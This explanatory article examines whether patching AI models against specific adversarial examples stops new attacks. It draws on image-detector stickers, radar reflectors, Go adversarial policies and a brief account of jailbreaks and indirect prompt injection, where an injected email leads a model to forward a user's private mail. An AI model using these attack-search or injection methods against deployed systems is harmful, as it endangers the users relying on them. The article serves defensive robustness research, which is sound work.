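# Patching AI models against specific adversarial examples, and whether the patches stop new attacks

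## Adversarial examples, patches and four levels of generalisation

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make an AI model give a wrong or forbidden output. It can be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a strange sequence of moves in a board game, or an email containing an instruction meant for the software that reads it. Once developers have such an input, they can usually patch the model with little work, which means changing it so that the input no longer succeeds. Researchers working on image recognition, the game of Go and language models (the systems behind chatbots) have studied whether patches also stop the attacker's next attempt.

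The problem is older than the current kind of AI. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces it to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by deliberately changing the text of an email. The term "adversarial example" came around 2014 from work on deep neural networks, models that learn large numbers of numerical parameters ("weights") from data. Researchers were surprised by how small a change could fool these models.

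### Attack methods and the examples they produce

For image classifiers, adversarial examples are usually defined mathematically. Given a classifier f and an ordinary image x with true label y, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to x and for which f(x′) ≠ y. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, the condition becomes f(x′) = t. Closeness can be measured by the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance between the two images, or the largest change in any single pixel.

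The requirement that an adversarial example be close to the original input is more a convention of this research than something attackers need. Someone trying to get a truck past a camera doesn't care how subtle the alteration is if no person will look at the picture. Serban and colleagues argue that small and large alterations matter equally for security because a machine cannot distinguish them. The broader definition, any input built to cause a failure, also covers attacks on Go programs and language models, where pixel distance doesn't apply.

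An attack method is a procedure that produces adversarial examples. A standard one for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near x, works out which small change to the pixels would most increase the model's error, takes a step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the permitted distance, and repeats, perhaps a thousand times:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · normalize(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

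Here L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is; ∇L is its gradient, the direction of steepest increase; α sets the step size; and Proj pulls the result back into the allowed range. Running PGD on a thousand photographs can yield a thousand adversarial examples, all from one attack method. Even if a developer blocks every one of them, an attacker can still use the same procedure to search for more.

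In Go, the input is a board position that an opponent steers the game into. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an "adversary" program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary learned only from its own moves because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

Attacks on language models come in two main families. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, distinguish them by who supplies the malicious text. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to break its own safety rules. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will retrieve, such as an email the user wants summarised, and the model may then forward the user's private mail to the attacker.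 Attack methods for both tend to repeat a loop of drafting candidate prompts, checking how the model responds and revising the promising ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, count creative human trial and error as one of these methods, alongside automated search. A method's attack success rate is the share of its attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### What the attacker can see

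An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradients that PGD requires. Anyone who downloads an open image classifier has this access.

Query access means the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs. The outputs may include numerical scores for every possible answer, or only the answer itself, which is all the public gets from a typical chatbot. Wang and colleagues let their adversary query KataGo's network on any board position, but did not give it access to the weights. They call this "gray-box" access.

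Sources define "black-box" differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for attackers who know little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to query it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military uses from the think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues use it only for attackers with no access to the model. It is safest to use "black-box" to mean only that the internals are hidden, and to say separately whether the attacker can make queries. An attacker who cannot make queries will typically build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result also works on the real one. If it does, the attack "transfers". Using an adversary trained against KataGo to attack a different Go program is an attempt at transfer.

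An attacker's level of access matters because a patched model is a new model. An attacker who can query it can start adapting on the day of its release, while one who has only a stolen copy of the old version has to rely on attacks developed on that copy transferring to the patched model.

### What counts as a patch

A patch is a change a developer makes to a model, or to a filter in front of it, to stop a known adversarial example. The developer might retrain the model on that example, add a hard-coded rule (such as forbidding a Go program to pass too early) or screen incoming text. Zhang and colleagues write that updating a model against one specific example is often trivial. One could then argue that a discovered attack works only once.

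Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, list four properties of a good repair. The repaired network should answer correctly on the inputs that went wrong, answer correctly on similar inputs, and behave as before on dissimilar ones, and the repair should be efficient to compute. The accuracy a repair loses on unrelated inputs is called drawdown. Their motivating cases are natural photographs and fog-covered digits that a classifier happened to misclassify. An attacker, by contrast, deliberately searches for inputs on which the repair fails.

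Researchers use "patch" more loosely. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use it for a short learned prefix that a vendor adds to a language model's input between major releases, without changing the weights. The prefix steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer one across a whole area, such as toxic language, so it is broader than a fix for one known attack.

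"Patch" can also mean an attack. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used the word for a printed sticker that makes a classifier ignore the rest of the scene and report, for instance, a toaster. They optimised the sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations at once, so that it would work almost anywhere in the camera's view. Zhang and colleagues use both senses in the same study, calling the attacks "adversarial patches" and the remedies "software patches". "Printed adversarial pattern" is a clearer name for the sticker.

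Two other defences are easy to confuse with patching. One is general adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the model the right answers to them. It is meant to protect against a whole class of attacks in advance, such as every alteration that changes no pixel by more than a set amount. A patch can use the same technique, but it responds to specific examples that have already been found.

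The other is a system-level measure, which leaves the model unchanged and adds a safeguard around it, such as a second sensor or a human check. In Zhang and colleagues' imagined scenario, the searching side combines cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and people review the positive detections. (If a printed pattern hides a vehicle from the camera model, people have no detection from it to review, so the other sensors have to detect the vehicle.) Shi and colleagues favour defences at every layer of a system because, they argue, nobody can list all possible attacks to train against.

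### One sticker, four levels

Suppose a drone's camera sends images to a detector, a model that marks the vehicles it finds in each image. Somebody puts a printed adversarial pattern on the roof of a truck, and the detector stops marking the truck. The defenders eventually notice, recover the image, and patch the detector by training it on that image with the truck correctly marked.

A(p, x) is the image of scene x with sticker p on the truck, and p₀ and x₀ are the original sticker and scene. The patch can succeed or fail at four levels.

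| Level | What the attacker does after the patch | Where the patched detector must find the truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat | Presents the very input that the defenders found | A(p₀, x₀) |
| Same attack, new input | Uses the unchanged sticker elsewhere | A(p₀, x), for other scenes x |
| Re-optimised attack | Runs the attack method again, on the patched detector | A(p₁, x), with p₁ a newly computed sticker |
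| New kind of attack | Exploits a different weakness | B(x), where B is some other alteration |

Success on an exact repeat is the easiest to check, since the developer only has to feed the recovered photograph back into the model. Outside a computer, though, exact repeats almost never occur, because the next flight will photograph the same truck in different light and from a different height. They are more common with text, since a jailbreak prompt can circulate word for word.

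In the "same attack, new input" level, the attackers put copies of the same sticker on a second truck, a bus and a truck parked in snow. This takes no new technical work, but the patch may still fail if the detector has learned to recognise the original car park and its shadows instead of the sticker.

The attackers then run their software again with the patched detector as its target, and print the result. This is a re-optimised attack, whether the new sticker looks nothing like the old one or almost exactly like it, because somebody has now searched the patched model for a weakness. Nobody had done that when the original sticker was printed.

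Finally, the attackers stop using stickers and bolt on panels that break up the truck's outline, so the detector classifies the truck as a shed. This is a new kind of attack, which the patch against stickers was not designed to stop.

The line between a re-optimised attack and a new kind of attack is less clear than the table suggests. For images, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish the attack space, the set of alterations open to the attacker, from the procedure that searches it. Under this distinction, a new search of the same space is a re-optimised attack, and a move to a different space is a new kind. Go has no such measure. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, compare the strategies used in the games to distinguish variants of a known attack from one that is "qualitatively new", which takes some judgement.

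Three of the levels are nested. A detector that withstood every possible sticker in every scene would also withstand the repeat and the old sticker in new scenes, because the old sticker is one of the possible stickers. The reverse is not guaranteed. The new kind of attack is separate from these three levels, because a detector could withstand all stickers and still fail against panels, or the other way round.

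Dai and colleagues' account of what they call resilience is close to this scheme. When a new type of attack appears, they want a model to resist it to some degree from the start, to recover quickly after an update, and to keep both its accuracy on clean inputs and its resistance to older attacks. They measure recovery by the updated model's error against the worst alteration in the attack space. This corresponds to the re-optimised level, so stopping the recovered examples would not be enough. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) is also concerned with time, because a slow update gives attackers longer to exploit the gap, and a careless one can bring back an old vulnerability while fixing a new one.

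### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a patch is to run a fixed collection of known attacks on the patched model, which is called a static test. For the truck detector, the collection would consist of the recovered photographs, plus other scenes with the original sticker added. This measures only whether the patch stops the repeat and the same attack on new inputs, because every sticker in the collection came from a search of the old model. A perfect score could mean that the weakness is gone, or that a slightly different sticker, which nobody has computed yet, would still fool the model.

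*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If the developer then modifies the defence, the attack has to take account of the change, so the previous test against an adaptive attack is out of date after every new patch.

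An attack can be adaptive without being white-box. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes adaptive attackers who see only how a defended language model behaves and revise their injected text in response. Its static attacks use fixed templates regardless of the defence. Rerunning a script that once beat another defence is not enough to make an attack adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues criticise this habit and argue that adaptive attacks must be tailored to each defence and cannot be fully automated. Rerunning a script unchanged against the patched detector does test the re-optimised level, though only weakly. To test against new kinds of attack, testers have to think of them first.

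The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are scored. Suppose one new sticker hides the truck in 30 per cent of scenes and another hides it in a different 30 per cent. An attacker who can pick the right sticker for each scene succeeds in 60 per cent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image.

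A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but even a good adaptive test cannot prove that it has none, because other testers, or the same ones with more time or computing power, might still find one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats the test result as an upper bound on the model's robustness.

A developer who reports that the patched detector now finds the truck in every recovered photograph has shown success on the repeat. The person who has to rely on the detector next week also wants to know whether it will find a different truck with the same sticker, a truck with a sticker computed after the patch, or a truck hidden by an attack that uses no sticker. Success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on the next. Whether it carries over depends on what the model learned from the patch and how easily an attacker can search again.

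## The argument that a discovered attack works only once

In a RAND study published in December 2022, Zhang and colleagues write that attacks "can only be used once" if the defenders discover them, because patching is so easy. The study also concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, mainly because they are hard to build and deploy outside a laboratory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the study for this gap between academic attacks and real operations.

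### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The defenders detect the attack.
2. Retraining the model on the detected example is cheap.
3. The retrained model resists the attack.
4. A replacement attack costs the attacker more time than the patch costs the defenders.

The conclusion is that each attack is spent once the defenders find it.

Zhang and colleagues include detection as a condition, assert that retraining is easy, and support the claim about resistance with a radar experiment. They say almost nothing about replacement. They leave it to other researchers to analyse a "continuous cat-and-mouse game", in which the attacker learns of the defences and responds. They do remark that an adversary is unlikely to keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defenders can spot it within a few days. That is plausible, but most attacks are easier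 to replace.

Without the premise about replacement, it follows only that one particular attack has stopped working, not that the defenders are now safe most of the time. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an experiment in which the other three premises held and the defence still failed. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and an established attack method called Carlini-Wagner, which initially fooled their classifier every time. They retrained the classifier on the original photographs plus 50,000 adversarial ones. It then classified 90.8 per cent of a separate set of adversarial images correctly, so the retraining had worked on the old attack. But an attacker only had to run the same method again on the retrained classifier, where it succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

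### Finding the attack and paying for the patch

In the scenario Zhang and colleagues imagine, people can review only a small percentage of the incoming intelligence, so a vehicle the model misses may stay hidden until somebody happens to check the right image. Decoys are easier to counter because the defenders can train on the false detections immediately.

The claim that patches are cheap is harder to judge, partly because one of the RAND study's authors also co-wrote a policy brief that seems to contradict it. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities are often only partly effective and can be expensive or greatly reduce performance. It describes a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise. The winning entry's accuracy fell from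 79 to 62 per cent, it needed extra training on more than a billion images, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time. CSET's *Hacking AI* likewise warns that developers often can't patch these vulnerabilities as they would ordinary software.

The two positions are compatible. Zhang and colleagues are talking about protecting a model against one specific example, which can be trivial. Lohn and Hoffman are talking about removing the weakness that makes such examples possible, which no one can do. Even a narrow fix may be expensive if it means retraining a very large model from scratch. Lohn and Hoffman mention that OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 and decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

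### Radar reflectors

The best evidence in the RAND study that retraining works comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar pulses sent and received along a flight path. A corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles, returns the pulses strongly and appears as a bright spot. Reflectors are cheap and portable, so they are a realistic way to interfere with the image.

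Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find vehicles in radar scenes and identify each as one of ten military types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. The detector scored 57 on unaltered scenes. When they simulated a foot-wide reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. They then retrained the detector on vehicles with a reflector at the centre, and it scored 56, almost as high as before the attack.

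Retraining succeeded against the same attack on new inputs, but this is weaker evidence about what happens when the attacker moves the reflectors. Zhang and colleagues tried to optimise the placement of three reflectors. A published search method kept getting stuck, so they checked every possible position on a few images and found that reflectors worked best when concentrated near a single vehicle. They report no such search against the retrained detector.

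Later work suggests that where reflectors are placed matters a great deal. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated four reflectors on and around a vehicle and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose their positions and orientations, without assuming that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. The optimised arrangements fooled a radar classifier 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent for random arrangements covering the same range of directions, so the extra bright spots alone can't explain the result. With eight reflectors, the rate rose to 82.2 per cent.

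These percentages aren't comparable with the RAND scores, because Lemeire and colleagues attacked classifiers that label a vehicle in an already cropped image and had no special training against reflectors. The experiment does show that a reflector attack has many possible versions, and that an attacker can search among them by computer before moving any real reflectors. It is unknown whether a detector retrained on centred reflectors would withstand such a search. The attack has also only been simulated. Lemeire and colleagues know of no validated flight test of any attack of this kind, and their own model ignores radar shadows and assumes that someone can position each reflector precisely. Zhang and colleagues also object that a cluster of bright spots may prompt the defenders to send a camera.

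### A Jeep in the desert

The RAND team's best-known experiment, which Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) detail in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed adversarial patterns outdoors. The team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. Their main targets were three versions of a standard object detector, trained further on satellite images, aerial photographs of cars and drone footage of a Humvee. They built the patterns with full access to the detectors.

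The attack worked very well in digital tests. Pasting the larger pattern into test images cut the Humvee detector's mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. A block of random pixels of the same size left the score at 0.71, so covering part of the picture does not by itself explain the drop. The score of the detector trained on aerial photographs fell from 0.45 to 0.

They then printed the patterns, four feet across, and fixed them to the Jeep. Neither account of the test describes the patterns coming close to hiding it. The patterns were meant to produce many false detections and suppress detections of nearby objects, but Hartnett and colleagues couldn't find a single frame in which one worked as intended. The later, less technical account by Zhang and colleagues describes a weak effect at an altitude of about 100 feet, where two of the detectors marked the Jeep as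 two separate objects. The effect disappeared at higher altitudes.

Scale was probably the main problem. Hartnett and colleagues had optimised a pattern 160 pixels wide on satellite images in which each pixel covered 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the pattern would be 48 metres across, about 40 times the width of the printed version, which is where the idea of a pattern as big as a football field comes from. In a digital test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to cancel its effect.

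The team acknowledge that they tried only one attack method and that, for all but one pattern, they left out a step that varies the pattern's appearance during optimisation to make it hold up better outdoors. That one was varied only in size and did no better. They suspect that an attacker with far more resources would still struggle, but they call this conjecture.

The Jeep experiment is relevant to how long an attacker would need to replace a blocked pattern, but not to whether retraining works, because nobody patched a detector in it. The first working pattern was hard to produce, and the next may be hard too, but it takes less work because the attacker already knows which paper, size and viewing distance to use. After a patch, they only have to run another optimisation and print the result. Hartnett and colleagues ran their optimisations on a single desktop computer with one graphics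 card.

Other attacks are easier to replace. Zhang and colleagues also tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted Mandarin audio. Simply lowering the recording's sampling rate cut the software's accuracy from 82 to 32 per cent, more than a sophisticated adversarial attack did. If the defenders trained the model on one altered sampling rate, the attacker could switch to another almost immediately. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, the defenders would do better to train across many rates, which would cover a whole range of replacements.

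### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a moving vehicle would be hard to hide even with a far better attack than theirs. If a pattern fooled the detector in 99 per cent of video frames, at 30 frames per second the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider that enough for a clever algorithm to track it. Lohn and Hoffman similarly argue that a single frame from the wrong angle could reveal a painted missile launcher.

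The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the RAND study acknowledges in a note. If they are, the chance of hiding through n frames is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent after ten seconds. But two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, with the same light and viewing angle. A pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

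Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied this problem in self-driving cars. They argue that detections close together in time are highly correlated, and they changed a tracking program to allow for persistent failures, which improved tracking with all three detectors they tested. In one of their examples, the detector misses a tracked car for three time steps. A tracker that treats the misses as independent, each with a 5 per cent chance, calculates an 11 per cent probability that the car is still there, compared with 87.5 per cent for one that allows for persistent failures. These were ordinary detector errors with no attacker involved, but a printed pattern that depends on viewing angle should also fail for several frames in a row.

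That could greatly change the 3.3-second figure. Suppose the pattern stops working for ten seconds at a time, whenever the drone reaches a bad angle for the attacker. If the detector still missed the truck in 99 per cent of frames overall, runs of detections would start an average of 1,000 seconds apart, or nearly 17 minutes, and the truck could travel a long way in between.

A second difficulty is that trackers don't start following an object after a single detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a recommended setting for trackers in self-driving cars. At 30 frames per second, the tracker needs about six consecutive detections to start following an object, and drops it after 60 consecutive frames without a detection. If a vehicle were detected in 1 per cent of frames, with each detection independent of the others, six in a row would take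 more than a thousand years of video on average. A tracker already following the vehicle would drop it in under three seconds on average. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops objects sooner, after nine consecutive misses.

A tracker built for sparse detections could use looser rules, which may be what Zhang and colleagues have in mind. But it would have to distinguish a single real detection from a false alarm, and the detectors in the desert footage also produced false alarms. Correlated errors might help the defenders, since an attack that fails for several frames in a row gives an ordinary tracker enough detections to start tracking. So the 3.3-second estimate could be too high or too low, and only real footage of a working attack would settle it.

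Tracking does make hiding objects harder. Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack that only suppresses detections must succeed over 98 per cent of the time to defeat the tracker they studied, which no attack then available could do. But they also found that they could mislead the tracker itself, sending it off in the wrong direction, by making the detector report a vehicle slightly to one side of its true position. In digital tests on driving video, this worked nearly 100 per cent of the time with three altered frames, compared with at most 25 per cent for attacks that only suppressed detections.

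### Swapping in a spare model

If defenders learn that someone has stolen their model, they could replace it instead of patching it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in which defenders split their training data into parts, train a separate model on each part and keep the spare models in reserve. Once the defenders switch to a spare, an attacker who stole the old model has to attack one they haven't seen.

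However, each model gets less data. On CIFAR-10, a single model trained on all the data was 73 per cent accurate on clean images and 18 per cent accurate under a transfer attack by an attacker who knew neither its architecture nor its training data. Models trained on a third of the data were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under the same attack. When the attacker had a full copy of the single model, that model's accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Swapping models therefore appears to raise accuracy under attack by 2 to 4 percentage points if a model is stolen, but to lower it by 6 to 8 points if none is.

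Even the small gain may be overestimated, because a thief would presumably know the spare's architecture from the stolen model. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, knowing the architecture made the attack slightly stronger. They suggest keeping spares only when theft is very likely. Swapping in a spare saves retraining time, but it doesn't help against an attack that the defenders haven't noticed.

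### The response loop

Zhang and colleagues describe the defenders' response using the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model of conflict from the military strategist John Boyd. The side that gets through the loop faster has the advantage. They attach rough times to each stage:

| Stage | What the defenders do | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe and orient | Detect the threat to the AI | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
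| Decide | Develop patches, other countermeasures and new tactics, techniques and procedures | Days to weeks |
| Act | Train personnel and deploy the changes | Weeks for people, hours for software |

The "hours" cover only the deployment of a finished software update. Detecting the attack comes first and can take any length of time. Developing a response then takes days to weeks, even though Zhang and colleagues say the update itself is often trivial.

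They compare this with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar systems. They conclude that it is important to quickly recognise when the enemy has defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. The comparison is good, but it fits a long contest better than it fits attacks that work only once.

In 1943 British bombers began dropping Window, clouds of metallised strips that hid the aircraft among false radar echoes. The Germans patched their radars by adding equipment to counter it. They also changed tactics, sending single-seat day fighters to hunt the bombers freely by searchlight, which relied less on radar guidance. Armed forces still use such strips, now called chaff, although modern radars have ways of telling chaff from aircraft. The attack remains useful after eighty years of being widely known, partly because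 it is easy to adapt. The strips have to match the radar's wavelength, so when defenders build a radar on a new wavelength, the attacker can cut the strips to a new length.

### How much of the time an attack works

A simple calculation shows why replacement time matters. The numbers are invented for illustration.

An attack starts working on the first day. The defenders take D days to detect it and P days to patch the model. The old attack then stops working, and the attacker takes A days to put a new one into use. If this cycle repeats, the share of time during which some attack works is:

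exposure = (D + P) / (D + P + A)

A includes everything the attacker has to do after the patch: noticing that the old attack has failed, finding a new one, and printing or installing it if necessary.

| Case | D (days) | P (days) | A (days) | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow attacker | 10 | 1 | 20 | 35% |
| Slow attacker, patch in an hour | 10 | 1/24 | 20 | 33% |
| Slow attacker, faster detection | 2 | 1 | 20 | 13% |
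| Fast attacker | 10 | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| Fast attacker, patch in an hour | 10 | 1/24 | 1 | 91% |
| Fast attacker, faster detection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Cutting patching time from a day to an hour makes little difference, because defenders are unaware of the attack most of the time. Faster detection helps much more, which fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to have people watch models for patterns of failure. But even detection within two days leaves the model exposed three-quarters of the time to an attacker who needs only a day.

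The formula also shows that the premise about replacement, as first stated, is too weak. Suppose a new attack takes two days to develop and a patch takes one. Replacing the attack takes longer than patching it, but if detection takes ten days, the exposure is 11/13, or 85 per cent. Exposure stays below half only if A is greater than D + P, which means that developing a new attack has to take longer than detecting and patching one.

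The value of A varies with the attack. It could be months for a painted field and minutes for a text prompt, and researchers have measured it for patched Go programs. An attacker may also work ahead. If the slow attacker starts developing a second attack as soon as the first goes into use, and the second survives the patch, exposure rises from 35 to 55 per cent.

The formula favours the attacker by assuming that every working attack succeeds every time, which the Jeep experiment shows is far from guaranteed, and that the attacker can keep paying for new attacks indefinitely. But it also treats all days as equally important, which can understate the attacker's advantage. Someone who wants to move a missile launcher on one particular night needs only one attack to work once, so a patch the following week comes too late.

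The worst case for the defenders is an attacker with a stockpile of attacks, who can deploy the next as soon as a patch stops the last. A is then zero, and exposure is 100 per cent until the stockpile runs out. If detection again takes ten days and patching takes one, twelve attacks would last 132 days, assuming each patch stops only the attack it was made for. If one patch disabled half the stockpile, the attacker would run out much sooner.

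## How a model is patched against a known input

How much of an attacker's stockpile a patch disables depends partly on how the developer makes the patch. In the truck example, the developer has recovered one photograph in which the detector missed the truck. They can train the detector on the photograph or on many variations of it, block inputs that resemble it, calculate a change to the weights that corrects the error, or attach an extra piece of network to handle that photograph.

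Sotoudeh and Thakur score a repair on efficacy, generalisation and drawdown. Efficacy is the share of the listed inputs that the repaired model gets right, generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs that weren't on the list, and drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. The tester decides what counts as similar, and usually collects more inputs corrupted in the same way. A high generalisation score is therefore evidence only that the repair works against the same attack on new inputs.

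### Fine-tuning on the found example

Fine-tuning resumes the training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. If the new data consist only of the recovered photograph, nothing in the loss penalises new mistakes on other images, and the model may forget much of what it had learned. Developers therefore mix the found examples with ordinary data and minimise a combined loss:

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_ordinary(θ) + λ · L_found(θ)

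Here θ is the model's weights, the two terms on the right are the average losses on ordinary data and on the found examples, and λ is the mixing ratio, between 0 and 1. The model learns the found examples quickly but forgets more when λ is close to 1, and it may still miss the truck when λ is close to 0.

Forgetting can be severe even when the training data includes ordinary examples. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repaired small language models that sort text into two classes. They fine-tuned all layers of one model, which judges whether a film review is positive, on 108 adversarial sentences and 800 ordinary reviews. The model then got all 108 right, but its accuracy on other ordinary reviews fell from 98.2 to 93.6 per cent. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they used 47 adversarial examples and 200 ordinary ones, and ordinary accuracy fell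 from 99.2 to 80.8 per cent. For the reviews, accuracy on new adversarial sentences from the same six attack methods rose from 22.3 to 50.2 per cent. On the harder task it fell slightly, from 37.4 to 36.3 per cent, so the model had apparently memorised the 47 examples and learned nothing about the attacks.

A more limited version, which adjusted 3,072 numbers in one layer, kept accuracy on ordinary reviews at 97.5 per cent but corrected only 76 per cent of the adversarial ones.

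The results also depend heavily on settings that developers choose by trial and error. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned a digit classifier on a few fog-covered digits, its accuracy on clear digits fell by 56 percentage points with one step size and by 8 with another. Retraining from scratch on the original data plus the new examples is another option, but it takes days or weeks even for a modest image classifier, and the original data may be private or lost.

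In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), fine-tuning repaired every one of a set of small medical decision networks in all five runs, with 0.6 seconds of computation per run.

### Training on many variants

A single photograph shows the sticker on only one truck in one car park. To teach the detector to handle the sticker in other scenes, the developer can cut it out, paste it onto trucks in hundreds of other images at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, and fine-tune on all of them with the trucks correctly marked. This targets the "same attack, new input" level. It takes little more effort than fine-tuning on one picture, but the developer has to guess correctly which part of the picture caused the failure and how that part might vary.

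Some tools automate the guess. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. DeepRepair learns the visual style of the failed images and redraws other images in that style. FSGMix uses a few failures to estimate how to distort the training images, then makes two distorted copies of each. The study compares 16 repair methods on the same image classifiers. Methods that retrain the whole model, including these two, raised accuracy by an average of 0.17 per cent relative to the original. Methods that adjust individual neurons lowered it by about 1 per cent. No method achieved the best repair results while also improving accuracy and avoiding harm to other properties, and all of them worked less well on larger models.

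These tools target ordinary mistakes and don't necessarily help against attacks. An adversarial attack on a digit classifier succeeded on 85 per cent of test images after repair with DeepRepair and 82 per cent after repair with FSGMix, both slightly higher than before repair. You et al. also cite an interview study in which practitioners said they didn't use such repair methods because they doubted the published results and feared side effects.

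### Blocking matching inputs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a rule that screens inputs before they reach it. The simplest rule stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the known input and rejects exact matches. It takes minutes to write and doesn't worsen performance on other inputs, because they still go to the same model. But an attacker can evade it by changing one pixel in an image or adding a space to a prompt.

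A looser rule rejects anything sufficiently similar to the known input. The developer can also train a classifier to recognise the attack, using the known input and variants of it. Either will catch more attacks but also block some legitimate inputs. If a service handles a million legitimate requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one in a thousand will turn away about a thousand a day, even when there are no attacks. The classifier is also a model, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it.

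Blocking an input doesn't produce the right answer to it. A chatbot doesn't need one for a known jailbreak, which it can simply refuse, but a truck detector that discards a suspicious frame still hasn't found the truck. The detector's blocking rule is useful only if it alerts someone who can look.

### Calculating the smallest change to the weights

Fine-tuning comes with no guarantee that it will correct every listed input or leave the rest of the model alone. Constrained weight repair turns both aims into a mathematical problem:

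minimise ‖Δ‖, subject to N(x; θ + Δ) meeting its requirement for every x in X

N is the network, X is the list of inputs and Δ is the change to the weights. For a classifier, the right label's score must exceed every other score, which is a set of linear inequalities on the output.

Patching is difficult because the output doesn't depend linearly on the weights. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output zero. Changing a weight that feeds such a unit alters both which inputs turn it on and how strongly it responds to them. The output can therefore change abruptly as the weight changes, and repairing even a single layer is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

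Sotoudeh and Thakur get around this by running two copies of the network side by side. One copy, the activation channel, keeps its original weights and determines which units are on. The other, the value channel, uses that on-off pattern to compute the output. While the copies are identical, the pair behaves exactly like the original network. The developer then changes one layer of the value channel only. For any given input the on-off pattern stays fixed, so the output depends linearly on the change:

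N′(x; Δ) = N(x) + JₓΔ

Jₓ records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight of that layer. The equation is exact, so every requirement becomes a linear inequality in Δ. If the developer measures the size of Δ by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, or by the largest of those values, finding the smallest Δ is a linear program, which existing software solves quickly. The software either returns the smallest repair for that layer or proves that no change to that layer meets the requirements.

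Their worked example is a network with one input and one output. It gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired network must give something between −1 and −0.8 at the first point, and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Three weight changes matter here:

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The smallest solution is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2, both at the edge of the permitted range. The smallest repair typically stops at the edge because moving the outputs further inside the range would require a larger change. This is a weakness against an attacker, because a slight alteration to the input may push the output back out of range. The developer can require a wider margin, but this makes Δ larger.

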